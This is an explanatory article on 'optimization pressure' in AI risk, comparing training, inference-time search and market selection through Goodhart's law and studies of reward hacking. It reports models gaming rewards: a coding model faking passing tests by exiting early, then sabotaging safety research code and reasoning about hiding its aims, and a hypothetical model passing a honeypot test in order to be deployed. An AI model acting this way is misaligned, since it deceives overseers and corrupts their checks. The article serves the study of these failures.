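# What "optimization pressure" means in AI risk arguments: training, inference-time search and market selection

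## Proxies, targets and three processes called optimization

In the literature on AI risk, "optimization pressure" means, roughly, how strongly a process pushes towards high scores on a measure. The phrase appears in a common argument about why advanced AI could end in catastrophe. According to this argument, people cannot write down everything they want from an AI system, so they rely on a measure that roughly tracks it, and a strong enough push on that measure drives results away from what they wanted. *Goodhart's Law*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this argument took shape, gives a short version in which a generally good stand-in for human values stops being good once a powerful AI optimizes for it.

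AI risk arguments use "optimization" for at least three processes. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters. In inference-time search, a trained system compares several possible answers or plans before it acts. In market selection, companies, customers and investors choose among AI products. Writers often don't say which process they mean, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of the three.

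### A chatbot and its ratings

Suppose a company puts a customer support chatbot on its website. The company wants customers' problems solved, for example a refund paid or a booking changed. That is the *target*, what people want from the system. Checking it is slow, because somebody has to look up whether the refund arrived, so the company asks customers to rate each chat from one to five stars and goes by the average. The rating is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists other examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research.

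A proxy can be poor before anyone optimizes for it. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which language models played customers with retail and airline problems, and the researchers checked separately whether the AI agent had completed each task. A blind panel of three people then rated 150 of the transcripts. Of the conversations the panel found satisfactory (at least 5 out of 7), 57.5% had failed the customer's task. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a good rating carried essentially no information about success. One transcript broke off in the middle of the task, solved nothing, and still got 4.6 out of 7. Ratings from real customers may be somewhat more informative, because a customer whose refund never comes will eventually notice.

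*Proxy divergence* means that the proxy keeps rising over time while the target stalls or falls. For example, the chatbot's average rating might climb from 4.1 stars to 4.6 while the share of problems it solves stays at 70% or drops to 60%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes the weak case, in which the target stalls and further optimization is useless, from the strong case, in which the target falls and further optimization does harm. Arguments about catastrophe need the strong case, since a stall only wastes effort. The Amazon result shows how much room there is for divergence once somebody tries to raise the proxy, but it is not itself an example of either case, because nobody was trying to raise the panel's ratings.

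### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general warning about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them by policymakers who want to use them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. (That wording uses "target" for the proxy people aim at, while the rest of this section uses it for what people want.) The social scientist Donald Campbell made the related point that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it.

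None of this explains why the link breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the target plus random error, selecting the highest score also favors lucky errors, so the top-rated chat tends to owe part of its score to a generous customer. If quality and error both follow bell curves with equal spread, a chat that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in real quality. This effect occurs with every imperfect measure, but it is mild, because in this simple model the highest-scoring chat still has the highest expected quality.

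*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the link between proxy and target. Friendliness and helpfulness may go together in ordinary replies, but the friendliest replies a model could write may contain little except flattery. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

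With *causal* Goodhart, somebody acts on the proxy, or on something that feeds into it, and the action breaks the proxy's connection to the target. For example, the company could make five stars the default answer on the rating form. Ratings would go up without any additional refunds arriving.

The *adversarial* variant requires another party with goals of its own. A chatbot vendor who knows that buyers compare ratings might ask for ratings only from customers who have just said thank you. The usual example, possibly apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

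*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that the original law was hardly about regressional effects. The second objection has some force for arguments about AI, because if mere noise counts as an instance of Goodhart's law, the law holds nearly everywhere and predicts very little harm.

The four variants also describe how a link between proxy and target breaks without specifying which of the three kinds of optimization breaks it. However, Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional and extremal variants need only selection among existing possibilities, while the causal one needs an intervention. Which variants can occur therefore depends on what a given process is able to do.

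### Three ways to push on the same rating

*Training* changes a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each next word. To train the support chatbot on its ratings, the company first fits a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how well people will like a given reply. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that should improve the score. After thousands of repetitions, the chatbot's new habits are stored in its weights, so they show up in every conversation even if its replies are no longer scored.

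Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta, using the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's reply. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some chats the model said goodbye turn after turn, very likely because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The helpfulness score also came from a reward model, so the drop is not a direct measure of the target, but the extra goodbyes were probably unwanted. The run took around 10,000 steps over one or two days.

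*Inference-time search* leaves the weights unchanged. ("Inference" means running a finished model.) The support chatbot drafts several replies to the same customer, the reward model scores each draft, and the customer sees only the highest-scoring one. This simplest form of search is called *best-of-n*, where n is the number of drafts. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in a live product, the Chai app, where people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters. The reward models learned from signals such as whether the user wrote back, and in the first experiments the system chose among four drafts. Across the experiments, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the number of new users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal, so their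 tests do not show whether users were better off.

This kind of search leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, so switching off the reward model restores its old behavior. The search must also be repeated for every reply. More drafts take more computation, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional draft tends to add less than the one before. The technique is still common, and the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Search can also compare plans instead of replies, as when an AI agent considers several ways to get a refund approved before trying one.

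*Market selection* works on whole products. Other companies that need a support chatbot buy the one with the best ratings. The losing vendors get less money, and fewer people copy their methods. This process changes which systems are in use and which ones developers build on next, without changing any weights or picking individual replies. A developer who chooses between two finished candidates before release is doing the same thing on a small scale. Bodhwani and colleagues also examined that step. Teams commonly let an AI judge score simulated conversations and then promote the agent with the higher score. Across 25 agent configurations, the judge's ranking agreed closely with real task success (a correlation of 0.94). But when two candidates were nearly equal, as is common in real release decisions, the judge scored the worse one higher in 31% of pairs, compared with fewer than 1% of pairs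 that were far apart.

Market selection is also slow. The Chai team followed new users for thirty days to measure how many stayed, and a company with a yearly contract for a chatbot may not choose again until the contract ends.

| | Training | Inference-time search | Market selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The chatbot's weights | Which draft the customer sees | Which chatbots are in use and get built upon |
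| What gets a score | Replies written during training | Drafts of one reply, or plans | Finished products |
| Who sets the score | The developer, through a reward model | The developer, often with the same reward model | No single party: buyers, users, investors, and developers before release |
| Length of one round | Seconds for a step, days for a run | Seconds for a reply, longer for plans | Weeks to a year or more |

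Real systems mix the three processes. In the Meta experiment, each training step included a small best-of-n search: the model wrote four replies, the reward model picked one, and the update adjusted the weights to make that reply more likely. This still counts as training because the weights changed and the change in behavior persisted.

### One explanation for all three

The *unifying account* holds that it matters little which process does the optimizing, because AI catastrophes are all at bottom one phenomenon, powerful optimization of the wrong thing. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) defend a related but broader scientific claim in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They count incentives, reinforcement and selection all as optimization, and argue that each creates pressure that pushes a proxy away from its goal, in brains and peacocks as much as in companies.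 Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, argues that a powerful AI will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates the true value, whether it compares options one at a time or climbs a gradient.

John and colleagues say that the pressure does not necessarily lead to failure, and they expect the market to be one of the things that limit it. Oliver Braganza, a co-author, told the University of Bonn (2023) that a firm whose internal indicators lead it to make unusable products would not survive. So market selection, which some accounts of AI risk list among the forces that widen the gap between proxy and target, can also narrow it.

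The ambiguity matters because people can use evidence about one process to support claims about another. If the unifying account is right, this is legitimate, and a curve from a best-of-n experiment is evidence about training runs and markets. But findings do not always carry over. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in training than a less accurate one.

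The Meta experiment is a more practical case. Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the hearts users actually gave, and they concluded that the score was useful for deciding which models to release. But none of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. The check was good evidence for choosing among such models, but it did not predict the goodbyes.

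## Training: how gradient descent shapes a model and where the gap can open

Training is the only one of the three processes that changes the model itself. It makes a very large number of small changes, each calculated with a short formula. A trained model's behavior can differ from what people want for two separate reasons. The reward may not match what people want, and the model may end up optimizing for something other than the reward.

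### What one update does

A *loss* is a single number that measures how badly a model does with its current weights. When a language model learns to predict text, for example, the loss is high if the model gave the actual next word a low probability. To make one update, the computer runs the model on some examples and calculates the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. This list of slopes is the *gradient*. Finally, it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

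new weights = old weights − α × (gradient of the loss)

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and α is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer then repeats the calculation with new examples.

This calculation uses only the slope at the current weights. It doesn't compare the current model with very different ones or predict where training will lead a thousand steps later. Gradient descent therefore doesn't plan ahead, though the model it trains may be able to. If a small change lowers the loss now, the update makes that change, even if it moves the model towards behaviour that causes trouble later.

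In reinforcement learning there is no correct answer to compare with. The model acts, and something scores the result. In the basic method, called *policy gradient*, the update is:

new weights = old weights + α × G × (gradient of log π(action | situation))

π(action | situation) is the probability that the model gave to the action it actually took, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes this action more likely. G is the *return*, the sum of the rewards that came after the action, usually with later rewards counting for less:

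G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Developers often subtract an average from G, so that actions with better results than usual become more likely and the others less likely. The return can therefore credit an early action with a later success, but only after the success has happened.

Suppose the support chatbot from the previous section answers a refund request with an apology in 90% of its drafts and looks up the order in the other 10%. The reward model gives apologies 4.0 and look-ups 4.5, so the average is 4.05. Each draft gets a push equal to its score minus the average, which is +0.45 for a look-up and −0.05 for an apology, so look-ups gradually replace apologies. Now suppose handing the customer to a human colleague would score 5.0, but the chatbot does this once in a billion drafts. A run of a million drafts will almost certainly include no handoffs, so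 no update will reward them.

Reward therefore reinforces behavior that the model has already tried, which also limits bad behavior. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using some cheats that would have earned more reward, because they never stumbled on them. However, all of a model's replies depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one reply more likely also changes the probability of others. The rewards given to sampled actions don't determine how the resulting habits will carry over to situations that never came up in training.

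### When the reward misses the target: CoastRunners

OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known example of a gap between the intended goal and the reward. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal well enough.

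The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its path to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it still scored 20% higher on average than human players. This was more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

Gradient descent worked as intended here. The agent got a very high reward, but the reward counted the wrong thing. If the agent had earned points for finishing, the same update rule would have discouraged circling in the lagoon. Clark and Amodei also suggest that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to prevent the circling.

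### When the model misses the reward: CoinRun

The other gap, between the reward and the model's learned objective, can open even when the reward is perfect. A model's *learned objective* is whatever goal, if any, it pursues after training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this gap. In its main example, an agent plays CoinRun, a simple platform game, starting at the left of each level and avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward, which matches exactly what the researchers wanted.

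In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from ordinary incompetence. They formally define it as behavior that earns little reward in the new environment but is still better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that each of several behaviors was goal-directed. An agent that walked reliably to the place where its goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999, while one that got stuck when it started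 from a new position had a probability of 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unworkable for large systems, so nobody can simply apply it to a modern chatbot.

Follow-up tests make the result harder to describe as one wrong goal. When the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the final wall, it kept going right and passed through in all 114 cases. But the system's *critic*, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference to its estimates. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, so "the learned objective" is at best a summary of the whole system's behavior.

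The stand-in doesn't have to match the reward perfectly during training. In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys offered more frequent signs of progress than chests, which may be why the agent pursued them.

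CoinRun is now mostly of historical interest, and researchers soon found ways to fix the failure. In the original experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after it saw the changed levels but got no reward information from them.

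Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a badly specified reward, like the boat, does something unwanted and still scores highly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal, like the one in CoinRun, scores poorly on the reward that trained it. In the changed CoinRun levels, reward and target fell together, so the failure was not proxy divergence in the sense of a proxy that keeps rising while the target falls. Stronger optimization pressure probably did not cause it either. As long as the coin always sits at the far right, the reward does not favor the coin over the wall, however many updates follow. Training on more varied levels helped, with the same reward and the same kind of update.

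### Reward hacking in production training

Both games are far simpler than the training of a commercial language model. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied the problem in a more realistic setting. (*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend.) The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in one version by training it on documents that described these methods. They then ran reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success, so that all the tests appeared to pass without a working solution.

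The model learned to cheat, which shows a gap between target and reward, because the company wanted working code but the reward came from the tests. As it learned to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways that the coding training had never rewarded. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. About half of its responses to simple questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

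After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. The researchers got better results with *inoculation prompting*, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%.

That last result best separates the two gaps. The reward was as flawed as before and the model exploited it just as much, but what it learned beyond the coding tasks was very different. The flawed reward explains the cheating but can't by itself explain the sabotage, which depended on how the model generalized from having cheated. The study is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks.

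### Does a trained model want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an old view in AI safety, that a capable model is likely to pursue reward itself, misunderstands what reward does. In the policy-gradient formula, reward is a multiplier on an update. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, or in Turner's image, it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent."

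Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot is tidying up, its computations are mostly about trash, so the updates that follow each press strengthen those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but it has never been reinforced for thinking about the button, so Turner sees no clear reason for it to seize the button. He calls a system a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, and he expects reward to be at most a secondary motive.

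Turner argues that if training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favors reaching goals and reaching red objects, as well as getting reward. The CoinRun agent fits this account well.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor the reward-seeking policy over time. The two policies earn the same only if the reward matches task completion perfectly, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. In the Anthropic coding tasks, for instance, a model that just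 tried to write good code would have missed the extra reward from cheating.

A second weakness is that language models differ from Turner's robot. The robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about it before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. The 2022 essay left this case open. Turner has since accepted the point and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. A model can hardcode an answer to a test without having reward as its goal, so this kind of cheating doesn't refute him.

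*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, develops the opposing possibility. It defines a *fitness-seeker* as a model that pursues its own selection, or something that very directly causes it. Such a model might seek reward, but it might instead care only about the return on its current action, or about being the system that the company deploys, even if that means getting less reward. These goals are plausible because each is a single aim that works in every training task, and none requires extra reasoning about some distant purpose.

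These differences affect whether developers would notice a fitness-seeker. Suppose developers credibly offer a model the highest possible reward for doing something harmful in a sealed environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, revealing its motive, but a model that wants to be deployed should refuse, because it expects developers to reject a model that accepts. If developers keep retraining until the warning signs stop, they may remove the first kind and end up with the second. Redwood Research describes these as idealized cases and says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

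Observing training behavior can't easily settle the dispute. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that very different motives can produce the same behavior in training but different behavior in deployment. A model might cheat on a test because it wants reward, because it has a narrow habit of making tests pass, or because it has a long-term plan that requires it to stay in use. The essay also acknowledges that models may change their aims by reflecting on them, which an account based on selection in training leaves out.

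A pure reward-seeker's learned objective is the reward, so the danger depends on how far the reward is from what people want, and on whether the model could take control of the reward itself. On Turner's view, the learned objective usually differs from the reward, but the difference isn't always bad. If a model came to care about working code despite a faulty test, its objective would be closer to what people want than the reward was.

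### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Much of this debate uses the language of evolution: training "selects" models, and goals are "fit." There is some mathematics behind the comparison. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyzed a simple form of mutation and selection for neural networks. It works as follows:

1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ².
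2. Calculate the change in the loss, ΔL.
3. Keep the mutated network with probability min(1, e^(−βΔL)), and otherwise go back to the old one.

A mutation that lowers the loss is always kept, and one that raises the loss is less likely to be kept the more it raises it. β sets how strict this test is. Because the test rejects only mutations that raise the loss, the surviving ones point downhill on average. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as the mutations become very small, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise that cancels out when averaged over many runs. Their simulations showed a similar match with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

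This connection is real, and it means that a process can follow the gradient without anyone calculating it. But the selection involved is minimal, because the proof needs only one network and one mutated copy at a time, not a population. In gradient descent as developers use it, the computer calculates the downhill direction and moves the weights, with no rival candidates to accept or reject. Saying that it chooses among all possible small steps stretches the word "chooses" a good deal.

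The assumptions are strong too, since mutations have to be tiny and the loss has to be a fixed function of the weights. In nature, the value of a trait often depends on what other organisms are doing, populations split into species, and sexual reproduction mixes genes. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those that also mutate the network's structure, don't correspond to simple gradient descent. The noise also differs, because random mutations scatter in every direction, while the noise in ordinary training comes mainly from the random choice of examples.

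Gradient descent can only reach models through a series of small changes from where it starts, so a high-scoring model may never appear. For AI risk, the main problem with the word "selection" is that it suggests training surveys all possible models and picks the one with the highest reward, in which case a perfect reward-seeker would win whenever it scored best. *The behavioral selection model* uses the term more carefully. It treats training as a contest among patterns of computation inside one network, which gain or lose influence over behavior, and it allows for the starting point and for options that the model never explored. Market selection differs from training because it involves a population of rival AI products.

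Evolution also serves as a precedent in these arguments. It selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans mostly care about other things, such as food and love. Langosco and colleagues use this as an analogy for goal misgeneralization, and Turner uses it to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it.

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that we can infer almost nothing about AI training from human evolution. Evolution adjusts genomes, which build brains that then learn for themselves, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. What the brain learned is then lost at death, except for what culture passes on. Pope adds that modern humans are more like a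 second training run than a trained model facing unfamiliar inputs, because their brains learned in the modern environment rather than the ancestral one.

Pope mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but the objection also weakens the use of evolution as evidence about goals, by Turner as much as by more pessimistic writers. Turner needs only one counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces an agent that wants it, and evolution still provides one. But evolution can't show how often gradient descent will produce the same kind of mismatch. CoinRun is better evidence on that point because gradient descent itself produced the mismatch, and because the researchers could shrink it by changing the training levels.

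## Inference-time search: how a system with fixed weights can still over-optimize

A model can earn much higher scores through inference-time search, without any change to its weights. It can write many answers and submit only the best one, or try something, look at the result and try again. If the search uses an imperfect proxy to compare options, more search can produce worse results. Experiments show this happening without further training of the model that writes the answers. The cause is harder to identify when the model's own learned goals guide the search.

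### Forms of search

Best-of-n always keeps the highest-scoring of its n drafts. A gentler version, *soft best-of-n*, picks at random but favors high scores:

probability of choosing draft i = e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λrₙ))

Here rᵢ is the score of draft i, and λ sets how much the scores affect the choice. If two drafts score 4 and 5 and λ is 1, the higher-scoring draft is chosen 73% of the time. If λ is 0, every draft is equally likely to be chosen, and if λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

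*Tree search* compares sequences of steps. A chess program considers a move, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards to find the best first move. The number of branches grows exponentially with depth, so practical programs explore only the more promising ones.

In *iterative refinement*, a model revises its work in response to feedback, which may come from another model or an automatic test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, had each model write a program, ran it on a set of tests, showed the model one failed test, and asked for a new version. They repeated this for up to eight rounds.

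*Evolutionary search* keeps a pool of candidates and improves them over many generations. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, applied a method called GEPA to system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the model with it on a few tasks.
2. Show the answers and their rewards to a second language model, which proposes a revised prompt.
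3. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks. If the average reward improves, test it on a separate set of tasks and add it to the pool.
4. When the budget runs out, keep the prompt with the highest average reward on the separate set.

Similar methods evolve whole programs that call language models. This form of search is the closest to training, because the finished prompt affects every later conversation, as new weights would. However, a person can read the prompt and delete any part of it.

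Finally, an *agent* can search over actions. It may compare several plans before doing anything, or it may act and adjust to what happens. A support agent can discard a bad plan before acting on it, but it can't easily take back a refund it has already sent.

### Four ways to divide optimizers

Writers on AI safety have split up the idea of an optimizer in several ways, but none of them matches the division into training, inference-time search and market selection.

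Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization process. A *selection* process can produce many candidates, get feedback on each and keep only the final choice. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and every decision along the way counts. Gradient descent is selection in this sense, and so is a market, if it works like natural selection. Inference-time search includes both kinds, since best-of-n is selection but an agent dealing with a real customer is a controller.

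Demski adds that the best way we know to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Such a system can succeed at finding plans that score well in its own model of the world and still get poor results in reality. A support agent might find an excellent plan for using a refund system that no longer exists. More search would not help, because the search can only be as good as its model of the world.

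*Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes programs that solve an optimization problem from systems that push their environment in some direction. A program can be extremely good at solving equations without affecting anything beyond its output. Skalse criticizes a passage in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk, in which software searching for a solution ends up planning to acquire more computers and eliminate people who might interrupt it. In Skalse's view, Bostrom doesn't explain how solving a problem leads to pushing the environment.

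One commenter replied that every program runs on a physical machine, so every solver affects its surroundings. Skalse's post had anticipated this objection by comparing a computer that solves equations very quickly with one that solves equations and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The second is doing something different, and it may even be worse at equations. Another commenter pointed out that a solver allowed to choose its own methods might pick a program that gets extra hardware to finish sooner. That is possible, but it depends on what the designers let the solver choose and whether they reward real speed or only an estimate of it.

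Demski commented that this was the same distinction as selection versus control. The two distinctions overlap heavily but differ for markets, which select among products and change the world as they do so.

Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) comes closest to separating training from inference-time search. A *direct* optimizer works out a good answer afresh each time by comparing options. An *amortized* optimizer has learned in training to map situations to good answers, so each later answer takes little computation. Millidge argues that the two carry different risks, because a direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized one is likely to stay fairly close to its past behavior. On this view, Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target holds for amortized systems but not for direct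 ones.

Millidge's distinction covers how a finished system answers, not how it was built or why people bought it. A prompt found by evolutionary search falls between its two categories, because the search happens in advance and every later conversation reuses the result.

The most recent proposal, Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (posted May 12, 2026), distinguishes *selective* from *predictive* processes. A hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work, whereas bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the resistant ones survive. Douglas warns that people tend to see intentions in behavior that selection produced, and then expect it to adapt sensibly to new situations. The distinction groups gradient descent with natural selection. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, but others defended the comparison. Tree search is predictive.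 Best-of-n is harder to classify because it filters drafts without planning, but the score it uses is itself a prediction of what people will like.

### A thermostat, a SAT solver and AlphaZero

Three systems show where these distinctions lead to different classifications. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. A *SAT solver* looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and other board games by playing against itself and uses tree search to choose its moves.

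| | Thermostat | SAT solver | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection or control | Control | Selection | Control, with selection inside |
| Solves a problem or pushes its environment | Pushes its environment | Solves a problem | Both |
| Direct or amortized | Neither, just a fixed rule | Direct | Both |
| Selective or predictive | Predictive, because of its designer | Predictive, because of its designer | A mix |
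| Training, inference-time search or market selection | None while it runs | Inference-time search | Training and inference-time search |

The two entries about designers follow from a footnote in which Douglas counts a system as predictive if a predicting entity made it. That rule is reasonable for explaining why a thermostat works, but it is less useful for judging what a system might do next, because it puts thermostats in the same category as hackers.

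The SAT solver and AlphaZero also show that extensive search can be harmless. The solver tests exactly whether an assignment satisfies the formula, so things go wrong only if somebody wrote the wrong formula. AlphaZero uses a trained network to estimate unfinished positions, and those estimates can be mistaken, but the rules of chess determine who won. The scores given to a language model's answers are usually much less reliable.

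### Why more drafts can make answers worse

Suppose the support chatbot's reward model ranks every reply that the chatbot might write to a customer. Real quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises in step with the ranking as far as the 99th percentile. The top 1% of replies, however, are pure flattery and worth nothing. The average quality of the chosen reply is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

The first factor is the benefit of having more drafts, and the second is the growing risk that one of them is flattery, which is always selected. Average quality rises from 0.49 with a single draft to a peak of 0.81 with nine or ten, then falls to 0.36 with 100, because at least one of the 100 is flattery 63% of the time. Meanwhile, the average proxy score keeps rising, from the 50th percentile to the 99th. The customer sees flattery far more often, even though the chatbot is no more likely to write it in any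 given draft.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They define inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true reward past a certain strength of search, while the proxy reward and the *KL divergence* keep rising. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's ordinary ones.

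Their main theorem applies to search methods, including best-of-n, that shift probability steadily towards higher proxy scores as the search gets stronger. According to the theorem, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The theorem's title describes reward hacking as inevitable, but only the second case fits the usual picture of early gains followed by decline, and in the first case search never does any harm.

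The theorem as stated is also too broad, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the only good replies are those in the bottom half of the ranking and those between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles. As n grows, average quality then falls, rises and falls again. Under best-of-n, average quality has at most one peak if the quality of replies rises once and then falls as the proxy score increases, as in the flattery example.

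The best number of drafts is the point where adding slightly more neither helps nor hurts. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues show that this n satisfies

∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where q(u) is the true quality of a reply at proxy percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. In the flattery example, the solution is about 9.5. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically, but it needs a sample of replies whose true quality somebody has already measured.

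In the first of two experiments, a small language model wrote 60,000 replies to one prompt. The researchers made the proxy agree perfectly with the true reward except among the top-scoring replies, where they reversed the relationship. True reward rose and then fell as they drew more samples. When the disagreement covered only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. The researchers had built the flaw into the proxy, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

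In a second, more natural experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models as proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then searched over 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward peaked and then declined. In others, the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, and not searching at all gave the best result. The "true" reward again came from a model, so the results directly show divergence between two models' scores, and only indirectly show divergence from what people want.

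### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

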